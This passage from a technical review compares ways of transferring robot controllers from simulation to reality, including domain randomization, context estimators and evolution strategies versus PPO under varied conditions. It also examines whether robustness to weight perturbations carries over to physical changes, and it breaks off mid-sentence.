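The team then moved on to a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the hand had to carry them out:

| Training | Average successful moves | Half of a full scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months at larger scale | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

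Each row covers ten trials with a cube whose internal sensors reported the angles of its faces. When cameras also had to supply the angles, even the best controller never completed the full scramble. With equal computing power, automatic ranges roughly doubled the number of moves, but the controller still didn't solve the cube. The largest improvement came with months of further training, during which the team also changed the network and the simulator. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total.

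Later work needed less equipment around the hand. In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in simulation. It uses a single depth camera to turn objects of unfamiliar shapes, even with the hand facing downwards. The median turn took about seven seconds.

### Legged robots and drones in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, domain randomization had contributed to walking robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions in races, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. They also credit calibration in both cases, and recommend reducing the reality gap as far as possible before training a controller to cope with the rest.

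Recent controllers for legged robots train with many kinds of variation. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) trains a maze-exploring robot while varying the size of its feet, the strength of its motors and the softness of the ground. It also delays terrain measurements by up to 60 milliseconds and gives the robot random pushes. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) trains a two-legged robot with delays of up to 100 milliseconds in its terrain map. Varying how much torque the motors deliver was particularly useful for climbing half-metre steps, where the knee motor can reach its limit.

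Real tests often reveal what is missing from the list. When *HuMBLE* (2026) first loaded its controller onto a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, the robot's ankles were too stiff. *HuMBLE* then added rough ground to the simulation to expose the controller to a wider range of ankle angles and impacts, which reduced the problem. This is a manual version of the cycle that Bongard and Lipson automated.

Evolution sometimes helps tune the simulator. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) trains its controller with reinforcement learning but calibrates the simulated motors with CMA-ES, one of the evolution strategies that did poorly on the e-puck swarms. CMA-ES replays the robot's commands in simulation and adjusts the torque limits until the simulated movements match the real robot's.

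Randomization isn't always necessary, however. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) tested three walking controllers on uneven ground in a facility that imitates the Moon's surface. The one trained on random slopes of up to 20 degrees did well and later crossed planks and grassy hills. But a controller trained without randomization also did well, and with the one trained on random friction, the robot fell in some trials. Jakobi's eight-legged robot had not needed random variation either. If a task tolerates a lot of error, success on a real robot is weak evidence that the variation helped.

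### Errors that no range covers

A setting can only be randomized if the simulator has it. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make this limit precise by treating every change of settings as an extra torque at the robot's joints. Suppose a joint has an inertia of 1 in the standard simulator and 1.2 in a randomized one. If $\tau$ is now the motor's torque and $\ddot q$ the joint's acceleration, then

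$$1.2\,\ddot q = \tau \quad \text{is the same as} \quad 1.0\,\ddot q = \tau - 0.2\,\ddot q$$

The heavier joint therefore moves exactly like the standard one with an extra torque of $-0.2\,\ddot q$. Changing other settings, such as friction or motor strength, also amounts to adding a torque, but the simulator's equations determine what form that torque can take. If the real error has a different form, such as a resistance in the motor that depends on the motor's position, no range of settings, however wide, will reproduce it.

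Cha and colleagues randomly draw the weights of a small neural network at the start of each trial, instead of drawing simulator settings. The network takes in the robot's state and outputs an extra torque for each joint, so the controller has to cope with a different unknown disturbance every time. On TOCABI, a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid robot, this worked better than existing methods in simulation and in reality. Akkaya and colleagues had also used random networks to imitate unknown physical effects. With this approach, guessing the right list of settings matters less, but the designer still has to choose how strong the disturbances should be.

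### The cost of a single controller

A controller that must work in many simulators may not be the best one for any of them. Take a robot that can either run or creep, on floors that are rough half the time and slippery the other half:

| | Rough floor | Slippery floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Creep | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Choose according to the floor | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

If the robot can't tell the floors apart, training selects creeping, which scores 4 points less than running on every rough floor. But if only one simulated floor in ten is slippery, running averages 9 points and creeping 5.9, so training selects running and the robot falls whenever it meets a slippery floor. Training on too wide a range of conditions can therefore make a controller overly cautious, while training on too narrow a range, or on too few difficult cases, can produce one that fails when conditions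 are difficult.

Wide randomization ranges can also make a robot's movements look less natural. *HuMBLE* therefore trains its controller on flat ground first and adds rough terrain only halfway through training, so that the controller learns natural-looking movements from human motion data before it has to deal with disturbances.

### Estimating the current conditions

As the last row of the table suggests, one remedy is to let the controller identify the conditions it is in. A network with memory can do this without special training. On OpenAI's robot hand, the controller with memory had a median of 13 successes, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two versions without memory. After the controller had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory correctly indicated in 80 per cent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

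A context-aware controller makes the estimate explicit. One network, the estimator, looks at recent movements and produces a short list of numbers that describes the current conditions, called the context. The controller receives this list along with its usual sensor readings. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, compared three ways of training the estimator:

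- **True settings.** The estimator learns to output the simulator's actual values, such as the mass of an object.
- **Next state.** It learns to output whatever helps another network predict how the robot and its surroundings will move next.
- **Controller's objective.** It learns to output whatever helps the controller earn more reward.

A robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. For each method, Iannotta and colleagues trained three controllers and tested each one in 60 real trials, using three table surfaces and four differently filled boxes. In a harder version, the box's centre of mass varied too. These are the average success rates on the real arm:

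| Training | Mass and friction vary | Centre of mass varies too |
|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 69% | 32% |
| Estimator, true settings | 71% | 33% |
| Estimator, next state | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator, controller's objective | 78% | 31% |

Only the estimator that learned to predict the next state was clearly better than plain randomization in both versions. Knowing the true settings helped little, perhaps because a real box doesn't behave exactly like a simulated box of the same mass and friction. In the easier version, every method scored between 93 and 99 per cent in simulation and lost about 20 points or more on the real arm, so most of the performance gap remained.

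The plain controller received only the current state and had no memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explicit estimate is better than a general-purpose memory like the one Peng and colleagues used.

### Inside and outside the training range

All these methods work best when the real conditions fall within the range used in training. In an early attempt to measure what happens outside that range, Packer and colleagues found that PPO's average success rate fell sharply, though results differed greatly between tasks. On the one-legged hopper, PPO succeeded in 86 per cent of trials with fixed settings, 40 per cent within a moderate range and 10 per cent outside the training conditions. On the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the related method A2C succeeded in 100 per cent of trials inside the range and 94 per cent outside it.

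Packer and colleagues also tested EPOpt, a method designed for robustness that trains mainly on the worst 10 per cent of trials. With PPO, it raised the average success rate from 71 to 85 per cent inside the range and from 48 to 59 per cent outside it. With A2C, it mostly failed to learn the tasks. RL², which uses memory to identify the current simulator, did worse than plain training under both algorithms. They concluded that plain training on varied simulators generally worked better than the specialized methods.

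This seems to contradict the results with memory on real robots. One likely reason is that Packer and colleagues used 15,000 trials per controller, whereas Peng and colleagues used roughly a million. Memory may help only after the network has trained enough to learn what to remember.

Later tests mostly confirm that identifying the conditions helps inside the training range. Iannotta and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum while gravity, length and mass each varied from 0.1 to 2 times its normal value. They then tested the controllers on new combinations from the same ranges. Plain randomization averaged a reward of −575, where values nearer zero are better. A controller that received the true settings averaged −384, and the best estimator did equally well. The real boxes' weights were also within the simulated range, so neither experiment provides much evidence about conditions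 outside it.

There is less evidence about such conditions on real robots, partly because it is hard to tell whether a real robot lies inside a simulated range. Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, and their controller still succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand and tied some of its fingers together. The hand could still make several moves, though they did not measure how often. These results are encouraging, but the crisps may have only changed the friction to another value within the very wide training range.

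### What the record says about the training method

Gradient-trained controllers have a far larger record on real robots than evolved ones, and on harder tasks. But the projects differed in more than training method. The OpenAI team had thousands of processor cores, a detailed physics engine and networks with memory. Hasselmann and colleagues evolved small networks for cheap swarm robots with 200,000 simulation runs each. Nobody knows how an evolved controller would have done with the resources used for the robot hand, or how PPO would have done on the e-pucks.

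Gradient-based training didn't always need more experience, though. The puck experiment used about 100 million steps of roughly 0.04 seconds each, or about seven weeks of robot time, while Jakobi's T-maze experiment needed the equivalent of more than 17 months. The tasks are too different to show that gradients are more efficient, but they do show that transfer doesn't require a huge amount of simulated experience.

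Most parts of this approach would also work with evolution. The objective at the start of this section contains no gradient, and a genetic algorithm could maximize it by testing each controller in many random simulators. Akkaya and colleagues point out that automatic randomization doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

The critic is an exception, since most evolutionary methods lack one. Peng and colleagues gave the true settings of each simulator to their critic but not to the controller. If a trial goes badly because the puck is unusually heavy, such a critic can predict the low reward, so the controller's actions aren't penalized for it. This could make learning easier under wide variation, but the finished controller won't necessarily transfer better than an evolved one that scores equally well across the same simulators.

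## Learning when training conditions vary

Evolved and gradient-trained controllers both rely on varied training to cross the reality gap. But variation also makes learning harder, because a controller's score then depends partly on the conditions it happens to get. For a single trial,

$$F = \text{skill} + \text{luck}$$

where skill is the controller's average score over all the conditions, and luck is how far these particular conditions raise or lower it. Suppose an easy floor adds 3 points to a walking robot's score and a hard floor takes away 3. A controller that averages 6 scores 9 on the easy floor, while a better one that averages 6.5 scores only 3.5 on the hard floor.

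A genetic algorithm that compares these two scores keeps the worse controller. An evolution strategy (ES) has the same problem, because it multiplies each perturbation by the score of a whole trial. If the copy with $+\epsilon$ is tested on the easy floor and the copy with $-\epsilon$ on the hard one, the update from this pair moves the weights towards $+\epsilon$ even if $-\epsilon$ is slightly better. Such errors cancel out over many pairs, but each round has only a limited number of pairs.

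OpenAI's ES replaces the scores with ranks, but this helps only a little, because a lucky controller can still rank above a better one. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that CMA-ES also uses ranks to be less sensitive to noise, but still needs the ranks to be accurate.

PPO's critic can filter out much of this luck. If it predicts 9 points on the easy floor and 3 on the hard one, the difference between the floors drops out of the advantage. This only works if the critic can distinguish the conditions. If the floors look identical, it can only predict the average of the two scores until the robot's movements reveal which floor it is on.

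### A volleyball game that depends on the launch

Milano and Nolfi tested how well the two methods cope with luck in Slime Volley, a simple simulated game in which two players try to land a ball on the other side of a net. They trained the left player against a fixed, previously trained controller on the right. At the start of each trial, the ball is launched in a random direction at a random speed. Early in training, the left player rarely reaches the ball, so its score depends mostly on how often the ball starts towards its side, and at what angle and speed.

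They trained ten controllers with PPO and ten with OpenAI's ES. PPO quickly produced good players, but ES failed.

Milano and Nolfi then changed the simulator so that every second launch went in the opposite direction to the one before, at the same speed. Both sides therefore received the same number of launches at matching angles. The range of launches was as wide as before, so the players still had just as much to learn, but luck had less effect on their scores, and this time ES learned to play.

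They also modified OpenAI's ES, which tests perturbations in mirrored pairs but normally gives each member of a pair its own random conditions. Their version gives both members the same conditions, so the difference in scores mainly reflects the perturbation. Over ten runs on the game with mirrored launches, it did significantly better than the standard ES. They did not report a test on the original game, so it isn't clear whether shared conditions alone would have been enough there.

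The recovery with mirrored launches is good evidence that luck had stopped ES from learning. It is less certain that the critic explains PPO's success, because nobody trained PPO without one. The networks also differed in size. Milano and Nolfi list 256 internal neurons for PPO and 64 for ES. ES tested each of its 40 perturbed copies in only one trial per round. More trials per copy would have reduced the noise, but the same budget would then have allowed fewer rounds.

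Milano and Nolfi expect the advantage to reverse on tasks where the critic can't predict the reward accurately. This prediction follows from their explanation, but they did not test it.

### How many trials shared conditions can save

Suppose the true averages of two controllers differ by 0.2 points, and luck has a standard deviation of 1 point per trial. If each controller runs $n$ trials in its own random conditions, the standard error of the measured difference is $\sqrt{2/n}$. For the true difference to be twice the standard error,

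$$0.2 = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 200$$

Now let both controllers face the same $n$ conditions. If their luck has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error falls to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}$. With $\rho = 0.95$,

$$0.2 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 10$$

Twenty trials in total, ten per controller, are then as informative as 400 were before. Subtracting a prediction that accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in luck would also make ten trials per controller enough, even in separate conditions.

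ES averages over many pairs, so the result for any single pair doesn't need to be this certain. But the benefit also applies to the whole step, because a correlation of 0.95 removes 95 per cent of the variance that chance adds to it.

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. *DC-Ada* (2026), a method for adapting sensors in teams of robots, uses it to decide whether a small change is an improvement. The technique reduces noise whenever the two scores being compared are positively correlated, which is typical when the change is small and the two trials unfold similarly. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which uses an economic simulation, finds that the benefit disappears without this correlation.

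A mirrored pair in ES is a good candidate because both copies differ only slightly from the same controller. But a correlation of 0.95 is probably optimistic for long trials. If one volleyball player returns the first ball and the other just misses it, the rest of their trials may have little in common.

### Random actions and precise strategies

PPO and ES add randomness in different places, which also affects the strategies they can learn. PPO randomizes the actions during training, so a strategy has to earn reward even though the robot's actions keep differing slightly from the network's average choice. ES perturbs the network's parameters, and each perturbed copy can act consistently for a whole trial, so ES can settle on a strategy that works only if the controller is precise.

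Milano and Nolfi found examples in the Atari games Centipede, where the player shoots at approaching insects, and Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. In both games, the ES controllers moved the player to one spot and kept it there. PPO's random actions would keep knocking the player out of position, so its controllers learned to play from many places.

Staying in one spot worked very well in Centipede, where ES averaged about 26,000 points and PPO about 4,200. In Breakout, the same strategy kept ES from finding a better one, and ES averaged 30 points to PPO's 350. Across 21 Atari games, with ten runs per game, PPO did significantly better in eight and ES in six.

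A strategy that needs precision may fail on a real robot. One of the obstacle avoiders that Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved without noise relied on turning exactly 90 degrees, which the real Khepera could not do. PPO's random actions would probably rule out such a strategy during training. But Milano and Nolfi did not test their controllers on robots, so their results don't show whether PPO's strategies transfer better.

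ES can also benefit from randomness in actions, if the noise is small. Milano and Nolfi added noise to the actions of three simulated walking robots. With a standard deviation of 0.01, ES did better on two of them and about equally well on the third. With the much larger noise that PPO normally uses, which starts with a standard deviation of about 1, ES did significantly worse on all three.

*Accelerating Evolutionary Strategy via Rao-Blackwellizing Realization of Uncertain Input* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2026) suggests that part of the problem is that ES discards information. Suppose a robot takes 10 cm steps and ES tests a copy that aims for 11 cm. Motor noise shortens the steps to 8 cm, and the robot does unusually well. Plain ES uses only the score and the 11 cm target, so it moves towards longer steps, even though the steps that did well were shorter.

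Their variant, PAES, uses what actually happened. If $\bar\theta$ is the current setting (10 cm), $\theta_i$ the intended one (11), $x_i$ the one that occurred (8) and $W_i$ a weight based on the score, then in the simplest case the two methods move in these directions:

$$\text{ES: } \sum_i W_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{PAES: } \sum_i W_i\,(x_i - \bar\theta)$$

Nakashima and Kobayashi prove that using the realized values in this way leaves the expected value of the gradient estimate unchanged and never increases its variance. For tasks with continuous states, they use an approximation. PAES needed fewer generations than plain ES on three simulated control tasks. Random actions made plain ES worse on one task, swinging up a pendulum, so Nakashima and Kobayashi used them only with PAES on that task.

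PAES resembles PPO more than plain ES does, because it makes the actions from high-scoring trials more likely. But it still scores those actions by the result of the whole trial, so a lucky launch in Slime Volley could distort its updates too. Nakashima and Kobayashi suggest combining PAES with a baseline, which would subtract an expected reward much as PPO's critic does.

### When the reward decides which method wins

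The choice of reward can matter as much as the noise. Milano and Nolfi trained two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2D, with and without a bonus for staying upright. Without the bonus, the robots trained with ES learned to walk, while those trained with PPO fell over after a few steps. With the bonus, the PPO robots did better, but the ES robots stood still and collected it.

Large random actions make it hard to stay upright early in training, which probably explains why PPO benefited from the bonus. But on a third task, where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, both methods learned to walk without the bonus and covered less distance with it.

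Milano and Nolfi conclude that a comparison provides little information about the methods unless each method has a reward that suits it. This also applies to comparisons under varied conditions, including their own volleyball experiment.

A method can also fail for reasons other than deliberate variation in training conditions. In *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026), PPO learned 20 times faster than ES on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but never settled on a good solution for Hopper or Walker2D. ES gave more repeatable results. Blaming a failure on variation therefore requires showing that the method succeeds with less variation, as ES did with the mirrored launches.

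### How often to change the conditions

Pagliuca and Nolfi (2019), in *Robust optimization through neuroevolution*, propose a way of evolving controllers that can cope with varied conditions:

1. Draw a set of random conditions, such as 20 starting positions.
2. Test every controller in the generation on this same set and average its scores.
3. Draw a new set every generation, or every few generations.
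4. Retest the best controller of each generation on a separate, fixed set of conditions. At the end, choose the one that did best in these retests.

The second step extends shared conditions from pairs to the whole population. The fourth step is necessary because the controller with the highest score has usually been lucky. If 100 equally good controllers each run one trial in their own conditions, and luck again has a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score will be about 2.5 points above the true average. With 25 trials per controller, it will still be about 0.5 points too high. Shared conditions reduce this error but don't eliminate it, because a set of conditions can suit one controller better than another.

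Pagliuca and Nolfi also recommend retesting any controller that survives into the next generation. Otherwise, a controller that scored well only because its test conditions happened to favour it could survive for many generations on that score.

They tried the method with five evolutionary algorithms. Three of them, CMA-ES, xNES and a simpler relative called sNES, adjust a whole distribution of weights. The other two were NEAT and a simple algorithm in which each parent produces one mutated copy and the best half of the parents and copies survive. The main task was to balance two poles on a moving cart from random starting positions. The total budget was fixed, so more trials per controller meant fewer generations. These are the average scores over 40 runs, where 1 would mean that the cart never failed:

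| Trials per controller | CMA-ES | xNES | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

With one trial per controller, CMA-ES and xNES did far worse than with ten, even though they could run many more generations. This makes it more likely that ES would have done better in the original Slime Volley game with more trials per copy. But OpenAI's ES was not among the five algorithms, and the best number of trials may differ by task.

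All algorithms except NEAT did better when conditions changed over the generations than when they stayed the same. With a fixed set of 20 starting positions, evolution can favour controllers that do well from those 20 and badly from others, which is a small-scale version of overfitting to a simulator.

Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, found that the conditions can also change too often. They evolved controllers for a similar cart, but also varied the slope and friction of the ground. These are the best results they obtained, on a scale up to 1,000:

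| Conditions change | Score | Trials per controller |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 659 | 200 |
| Every generation | 710 | 25 |
| Every 100 generations | 760 | 25 |

Changing the conditions at intervals anywhere from 10 to 200 generations gave similar results. Changing them every 100 generations worked better than changing them every generation, even when Milano and colleagues gave every version the same number of generations. So the extra computation needed to retest all the parents every generation wasn't the only reason that version did worse.

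Evolution may need new conditions to keep changing the controllers, but also enough time to adapt them before the conditions change again. Consistent with this, the controllers' weights and behaviour changed most during evolution when the conditions changed every 100 generations. Controllers that changed more also tended to perform better, with a correlation of about 0.5, but this doesn't prove that the changes caused the better performance.

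Changing the conditions only occasionally works best for some algorithms but not all. In Pagliuca and Nolfi's experiments, CMA-ES did best when the conditions changed every 10 to 50 generations. It scored 0.57 when they changed every 25 generations, compared with 0.46 for every generation and 0.36 for a fixed set. But xNES and sNES scored highest when the conditions changed every generation. CMA-ES and xNES are closely related, so this difference is surprising, and nobody seems to have explained it.

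CMA-ES and xNES did best on the cart and were among the best in a car-racing game and a simulated foraging task for ten robots. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest two reasons. These algorithms build up an estimate of the gradient over many generations, which averages out some of the luck. They also favour weights that still work when changed slightly, and controllers with such weights may cope better with changes in the world. The experiments don't show which reason matters more. An earlier paper, *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2018), also found that xNES was much better than most other evolutionary methods at pole balancing.

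In the racing experiments, luck affected the scores and each controller had only three trials, yet the best evolved driver scored about 9 per cent more than the best driver that human programmers had written for the game. However, the evolved drivers were trained and tested on the same track, and only their starting positions varied.

### Tasks that change during training

Conditions can also change much more slowly, so that a controller trains on one task for a long time before switching to another. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's ES, a genetic algorithm (GA), PPO and four modified versions of PPO in this situation. Each run had 20 stages, with either a new task at every stage or two tasks that alternated. Between stages, they shifted the sensor readings, changed the physics or reversed the effect of the actions,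 without signalling that the task had changed.

The study measured how well each method learned a task and how much of that performance it had lost by the end of the run. In 8 of the 18 settings, ES had the best balance between learning and retention and significantly beat every version of PPO. In no setting did a version of PPO have the best balance and significantly beat ES. The GA was the best at learning new tasks in 10 settings, but it always forgot more than ES.

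PPO's main problem was gradually losing the ability to learn new tasks. The modified versions often learned better but usually forgot more as a result. HalfCheetah was an exception because PPO and its variants earned more reward there than the evolved controllers. They also did so when the task stayed the same, so changing the task doesn't explain their advantage.

This is consistent with the volleyball result. When conditions change from trial to trial, a critic probably helps separate skill from luck. When they stay the same for a long time, luck matters less, and a method has to keep learning without losing what it has already learned. So neither family learns better under every kind of variation.

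Learning well under varied conditions is also different from coping with conditions outside the training range. Pagliuca and Nolfi, as well as Milano and colleagues, tested their carts in new conditions drawn from the same ranges as in training, so these were not out-of-distribution tests. The Slime Volley players faced the same opponent and the same kinds of launches throughout.

Nisioti and colleagues compared the methods on Kinetix, a collection of physics puzzles in which both the robot's body and the best behavior can change from level to level. With the same amount of computation, ES and the GA learned these levels better than PPO and its variants did. But none of the methods could solve a new level without further training.

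## Robustness to changes in the weights, and whether it extends to changes in the world

An evolution strategy (ES) scores a controller by the average performance of its perturbed copies, so it should find controllers that still work after small random changes to their weights. But when a controller moves from the simulator to a real robot, its weights stay the same while the floor, the motors or the body change. A controller that tolerates changes to its weights won't necessarily tolerate these physical changes.

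### Why ES prefers broad peaks

Let $f(\theta)$ be the fitness of a controller with weights $\theta$, and let $\sigma$ set the size of the noise. The average that ES maximizes is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

Allen, Raisbeck and Lee (2022), in *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the older finite-difference method takes similar measurements but uses them to estimate the gradient of $f$ itself, and that this estimate is biased.

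If the noise is small, a second-order approximation shows how $J$ and $f$ differ:

$$f(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) \approx f(\theta) + \sigma\,\epsilon^{T}\nabla f(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\epsilon^{T} H \epsilon$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the fitness curves around $\theta$. The components of $\epsilon$ are independent and average to zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. So do the products of different components in the last term. The squares average to one, which leaves the sum of the diagonal of $H$, called its trace:

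$$J(\theta) \approx f(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

At the top of a peak, fitness curves downwards, so the trace is negative and the second term is a penalty. The penalty is larger for sharp peaks than for broad ones, and it quadruples when the noise doubles.

Suppose a controller has a single weight, and the fitness has two bell-shaped peaks, far apart. One is 10 high with a width of 0.1, and the other is 8 high with a width of 1. For a peak of height $h$ and width $w$, the average at the top is exactly

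$$J = \frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

With noise of 0.5, this gives about 1.96 for the narrow peak and 7.16 for the broad one. An algorithm that maximizes $f$ should choose the narrow peak, while one that maximizes $J$ should choose the broad one. The trace approximation is close for the broad peak, at 7.0, but far too low for the narrow one, at −115, because it is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the width of the peak.

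The preference depends on the amount of noise. Below about 0.076, the narrow peak has the higher average again. ES also searches locally, so it can move from a narrow peak to a broad one only if its cloud of samples spreads far enough to reveal the difference.

Lehman and colleagues show on artificial landscapes that this can be a disadvantage. On a ridge that rose steadily but narrowed, ES with noise of 0.12 stopped partway because too many copies would have fallen off the sides farther up, while ordinary gradient ascent reached the end. On a hill with a small hole of zero fitness at its summit, the centre of ES's cloud of copies settled in the hole when the noise was 0.16, since most of the copies landed on the high ground around it. If the centre is the controller that goes onto the robot, that controller has zero fitness.

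### Shifted peaks and lowered peaks

Now suppose the world changes in a way that moves both peaks by 0.3, while each controller keeps the weight that used to be best:

$$10\,e^{-0.3^2/(2 \times 0.1^2)} \approx 0.11 \qquad\qquad 8\,e^{-0.3^2/(2 \times 1^2)} \approx 7.65$$

The controller from the narrow peak is now almost useless, while the one from the broad peak has lost less than 5 per cent. Flatness helps here because moving the landscape by 0.3 has the same effect as moving the weight by 0.3 in the opposite direction, and ES has trained the controller to tolerate changes in the weight.

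But a change in the world can also lower a peak without moving it. Suppose the controllers on the broad peak all make a robot push off hard with its back feet, each in a slightly different way, while the narrow peak is a delicate gait that hardly depends on grip. On ice, the broad peak might drop from a score of 8 to 2 while the narrow one stays at 10. The controllers on the broad peak would still score about the same as each other, but they would all score badly because they share a weakness that could not be detected from the peak's flatness in the old world.

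### Humanoid walkers with altered weights

Lehman and colleagues tested whether the preference for flat regions appears in real training runs. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk quickly without wasting energy, using a genetic algorithm (GA), OpenAI's ES, and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a gradient-based forerunner of PPO. All three methods trained the same network of about 167,000 weights. To compare controllers that walked about equally well, the researchers took ten from each method, all scoring about 6,000.

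They then made 1,000 altered versions of each controller by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights, and ran each version 100 times. A controller's robustness was the median score of its altered versions divided by its original score. By this measure, ES controllers were significantly more robust than those from TRPO and the GA.

ES had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same noise level, 0.02. TRPO's training included no random changes to the weights. The GA's did, but its mutations were about nine times smaller, because larger ones ruined too many of its controllers. The researchers therefore also tested the GA's controllers with these smaller mutations, and found them still less robust than ES controllers under the larger noise.

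TRPO was also significantly more robust than the GA, even when the GA's controllers faced only the smaller mutations, so it is hard to credit evolution in general for robustness. The GA and ES vary the weights in the same way, but the GA selects individuals that score well, whether or not their neighbours do. Its tolerance of mutation is at best a side effect. Lehman and colleagues expect this effect to be stronger when mutation rates are high and the best individual isn't carried over unchanged, but the GA in this experiment needed small mutations.

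Other evolution strategies may behave differently too. OpenAI's ES has a fixed noise level, so it can't settle on a peak much narrower than the cloud of weights it samples. An algorithm that adjusts its noise, such as xNES, could shrink the cloud until a narrow peak scores well. Lehman and colleagues left open both whether this happens and whether robust weights make a controller robust to noise in its environment.

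### A second measurement

A fixed amount of noise is a poor measure of distance between controllers, because weights of different sizes can produce the same behaviour. A ReLU neuron, which passes on positive values and blocks negative ones, behaves the same with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1 as it does with weights of 10 and 0.1. But adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight increases the neuron's effect by 10 per cent in the first case and doubles it in the second, so the second version looks much more fragile.

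This exact swap doesn't apply to the humanoid networks, because they didn't use ReLU neurons. But Lehman and colleagues added the same noise regardless of the weights' size, so part of the difference between methods could come from larger weights rather than a flatter landscape.

Nisioti and colleagues dealt with this by making the noise in each layer proportional to the size of its weights. On simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on navigation through simulated rooms, they increased the noise until half of the altered controllers could no longer solve the task. ES controllers tolerated the most noise, and more than PPO controllers in every setting. GA controllers came second this time, ahead of PPO controllers.

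The different ranking may be due to the GA's settings. On the simple control tasks, its mutations were five times as large as the noise in ES, instead of a ninth as large. Nisioti and colleagues also tested the average of the GA's population rather than one of its members, and the average may lie nearer the middle of a flat region than the best individual does. The finding about ES has held up in two studies with different measures, but whether a GA or a gradient-based method finds flatter regions seems to depend on details like these.

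ES itself makes random changes to the weights, so testing with random changes could still be unfair to PPO. Nisioti and colleagues therefore also changed the PPO controllers' weights in the direction of PPO's own updates, and found that the controllers tolerated no more change in that direction than in random ones.

Their experiments also give some evidence about changes in the world. After each change to the sensors, physics or actions, they measured the controller's score before it trained on the new version. ES had the best score in 10 of 14 settings and was significantly better than every gradient-based method in 8. This is what one would expect if flatness helps transfer.

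However, many of the task versions were repeats. Some settings alternated between two tasks, and others visited each of ten tasks twice, so a controller could do well by remembering an earlier visit. Controllers could not do this on the Kinetix puzzles, where each level appeared only once, and no method transferred there. The results are stronger evidence that ES retains what it has learned than that it copes with unfamiliar conditions.

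Nisioti and colleagues also found that methods balanced learning and forgetting better when more of their slightly altered controllers could solve both the current task and the next one. The measure already includes success on the next task, which weakens this link. A region of weights that solve the current task can be wide and still not overlap with the next task's solutions, as in the icy floor example.

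### Which physical changes act like weight changes

One can work out for some faults whether they amount to a change in the weights. Consider a small network that turns sensor readings $s$ into motor commands $a$:

$$a = W_2 \tanh(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2$$

If every motor delivers only 90 per cent of what the network commands, the robot behaves exactly as if $W_2$ and $b_2$ were 10 per cent smaller. If a sensor always reads too high by the same amount, so that $s$ becomes $s + c$, then

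$$W_1(s + c) + b_1 = W_1 s + (b_1 + W_1 c)$$

and the effect is the same as changing $b_1$. Other changes have no such equivalent:

| Change on the robot | Equivalent change in the network |
|---|---|
| Motors deliver 90% of every command | Output weights and biases shrink by 10% |
| A motor has a constant offset | One output bias shifts |
| A sensor reads too high by a constant amount | First-layer biases shift |
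| A sensor exaggerates every reading by 10% | The weights from that sensor grow by 10% |
| A motor runs backwards | The weights and bias of that output change sign |
| Sensor or motor noise changes at every step | None, because the weights would have to change at every step |
| Readings arrive late | None, if the network has no memory |
| The body is heavier or the floor more slippery | Usually none |

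The first row assumes that the network's output directly sets the motor's force. On a robot like ANYmal, the network only sets target positions for a separate control loop. A weak motor then also weakens the loop's response to position errors, an effect that smaller network outputs alone would not reproduce.

Changes in mass and friction are harder to express as changes in the weights. Cha and colleagues showed that a heavier joint moves like the original one with an extra torque that depends on its acceleration. If the controller doesn't receive the acceleration, it may be unable to produce that torque with any weights. Flatness could still help if the same region of weights also tolerates unexpected forces, but this would need to be tested.

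A change in the world may be too large to tolerate even when it is exactly equivalent to a change in the weights. A motor that runs backwards has the same effect as reversing the sign of the weights that feed it, which is far outside any reasonable cloud of perturbed weights. Nisioti and colleagues also reversed the order of the actions in two control tasks, Acrobot and MountainCar, which amounts to rearranging the output weights, and ES learned only one of the two orders.

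Direction matters too. Suppose two controllers have the same fitness and two weights each. Controller A's fitness curves by −1 along the first weight and −99 along the second, while controller B's curves by −60 along both. The traces are −100 and −120, so ES prefers A. But if a fault shifts the second weight by 0.1, the losses are

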